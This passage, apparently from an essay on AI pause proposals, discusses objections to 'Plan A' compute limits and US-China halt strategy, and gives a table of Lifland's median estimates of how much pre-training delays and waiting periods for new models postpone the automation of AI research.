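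One critic of Plan A fears that limits on data centres would fail because researchers might find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wants to restrict what researchers may publish and teach, and ideally to stop the creation of new models. One of Plan A's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases. Another participant pointed out that if both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it secretly, and the agreement might collapse. This objection applies to any long halt that relies on counting chips, and becomes more serious the longer the halt lasts.

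One reader answered Amodei's question about what to do with extra time by saying that people should use the decades to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. A Plan A author was less enthusiastic. He thought that raising intelligence across the whole population would take at least 30 years, and that a small group of enhanced people might just build superintelligence faster.

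Lifland would begin with a halt to AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate a long slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A short pause would still be useful, mainly because it would allow time for diplomacy. If it produced an agreement, waiting would be less risky and a longer halt would become worthwhile.

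### How much delay a pause produces

A pause usually delays dangerous capabilities by much less than its calendar length. Lifland's estimates cover two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
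|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pre-training | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delay is only two or three days, roughly 6% of six weeks, because a run that starts in January can use a better method than it would have had in November. A waiting period causes more delay relative to its length because it applies to each new model and keeps the best model out of the research that produces the next one.

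More than 100 people who move to security and alignment for six weeks still do six weeks of safety work, whatever happens to capabilities. But if the forecast is right, the delay gives them only two or three more days before dangerous models arrive.

These estimates are medians from wide distributions. Lifland generously assumes that the longer waiting period begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid much of the delay by releasing many small updates. Even on Lifland's assumptions, the waiting period postpones full automation of AI research by only about two months, and Lifland recommends a longer one.
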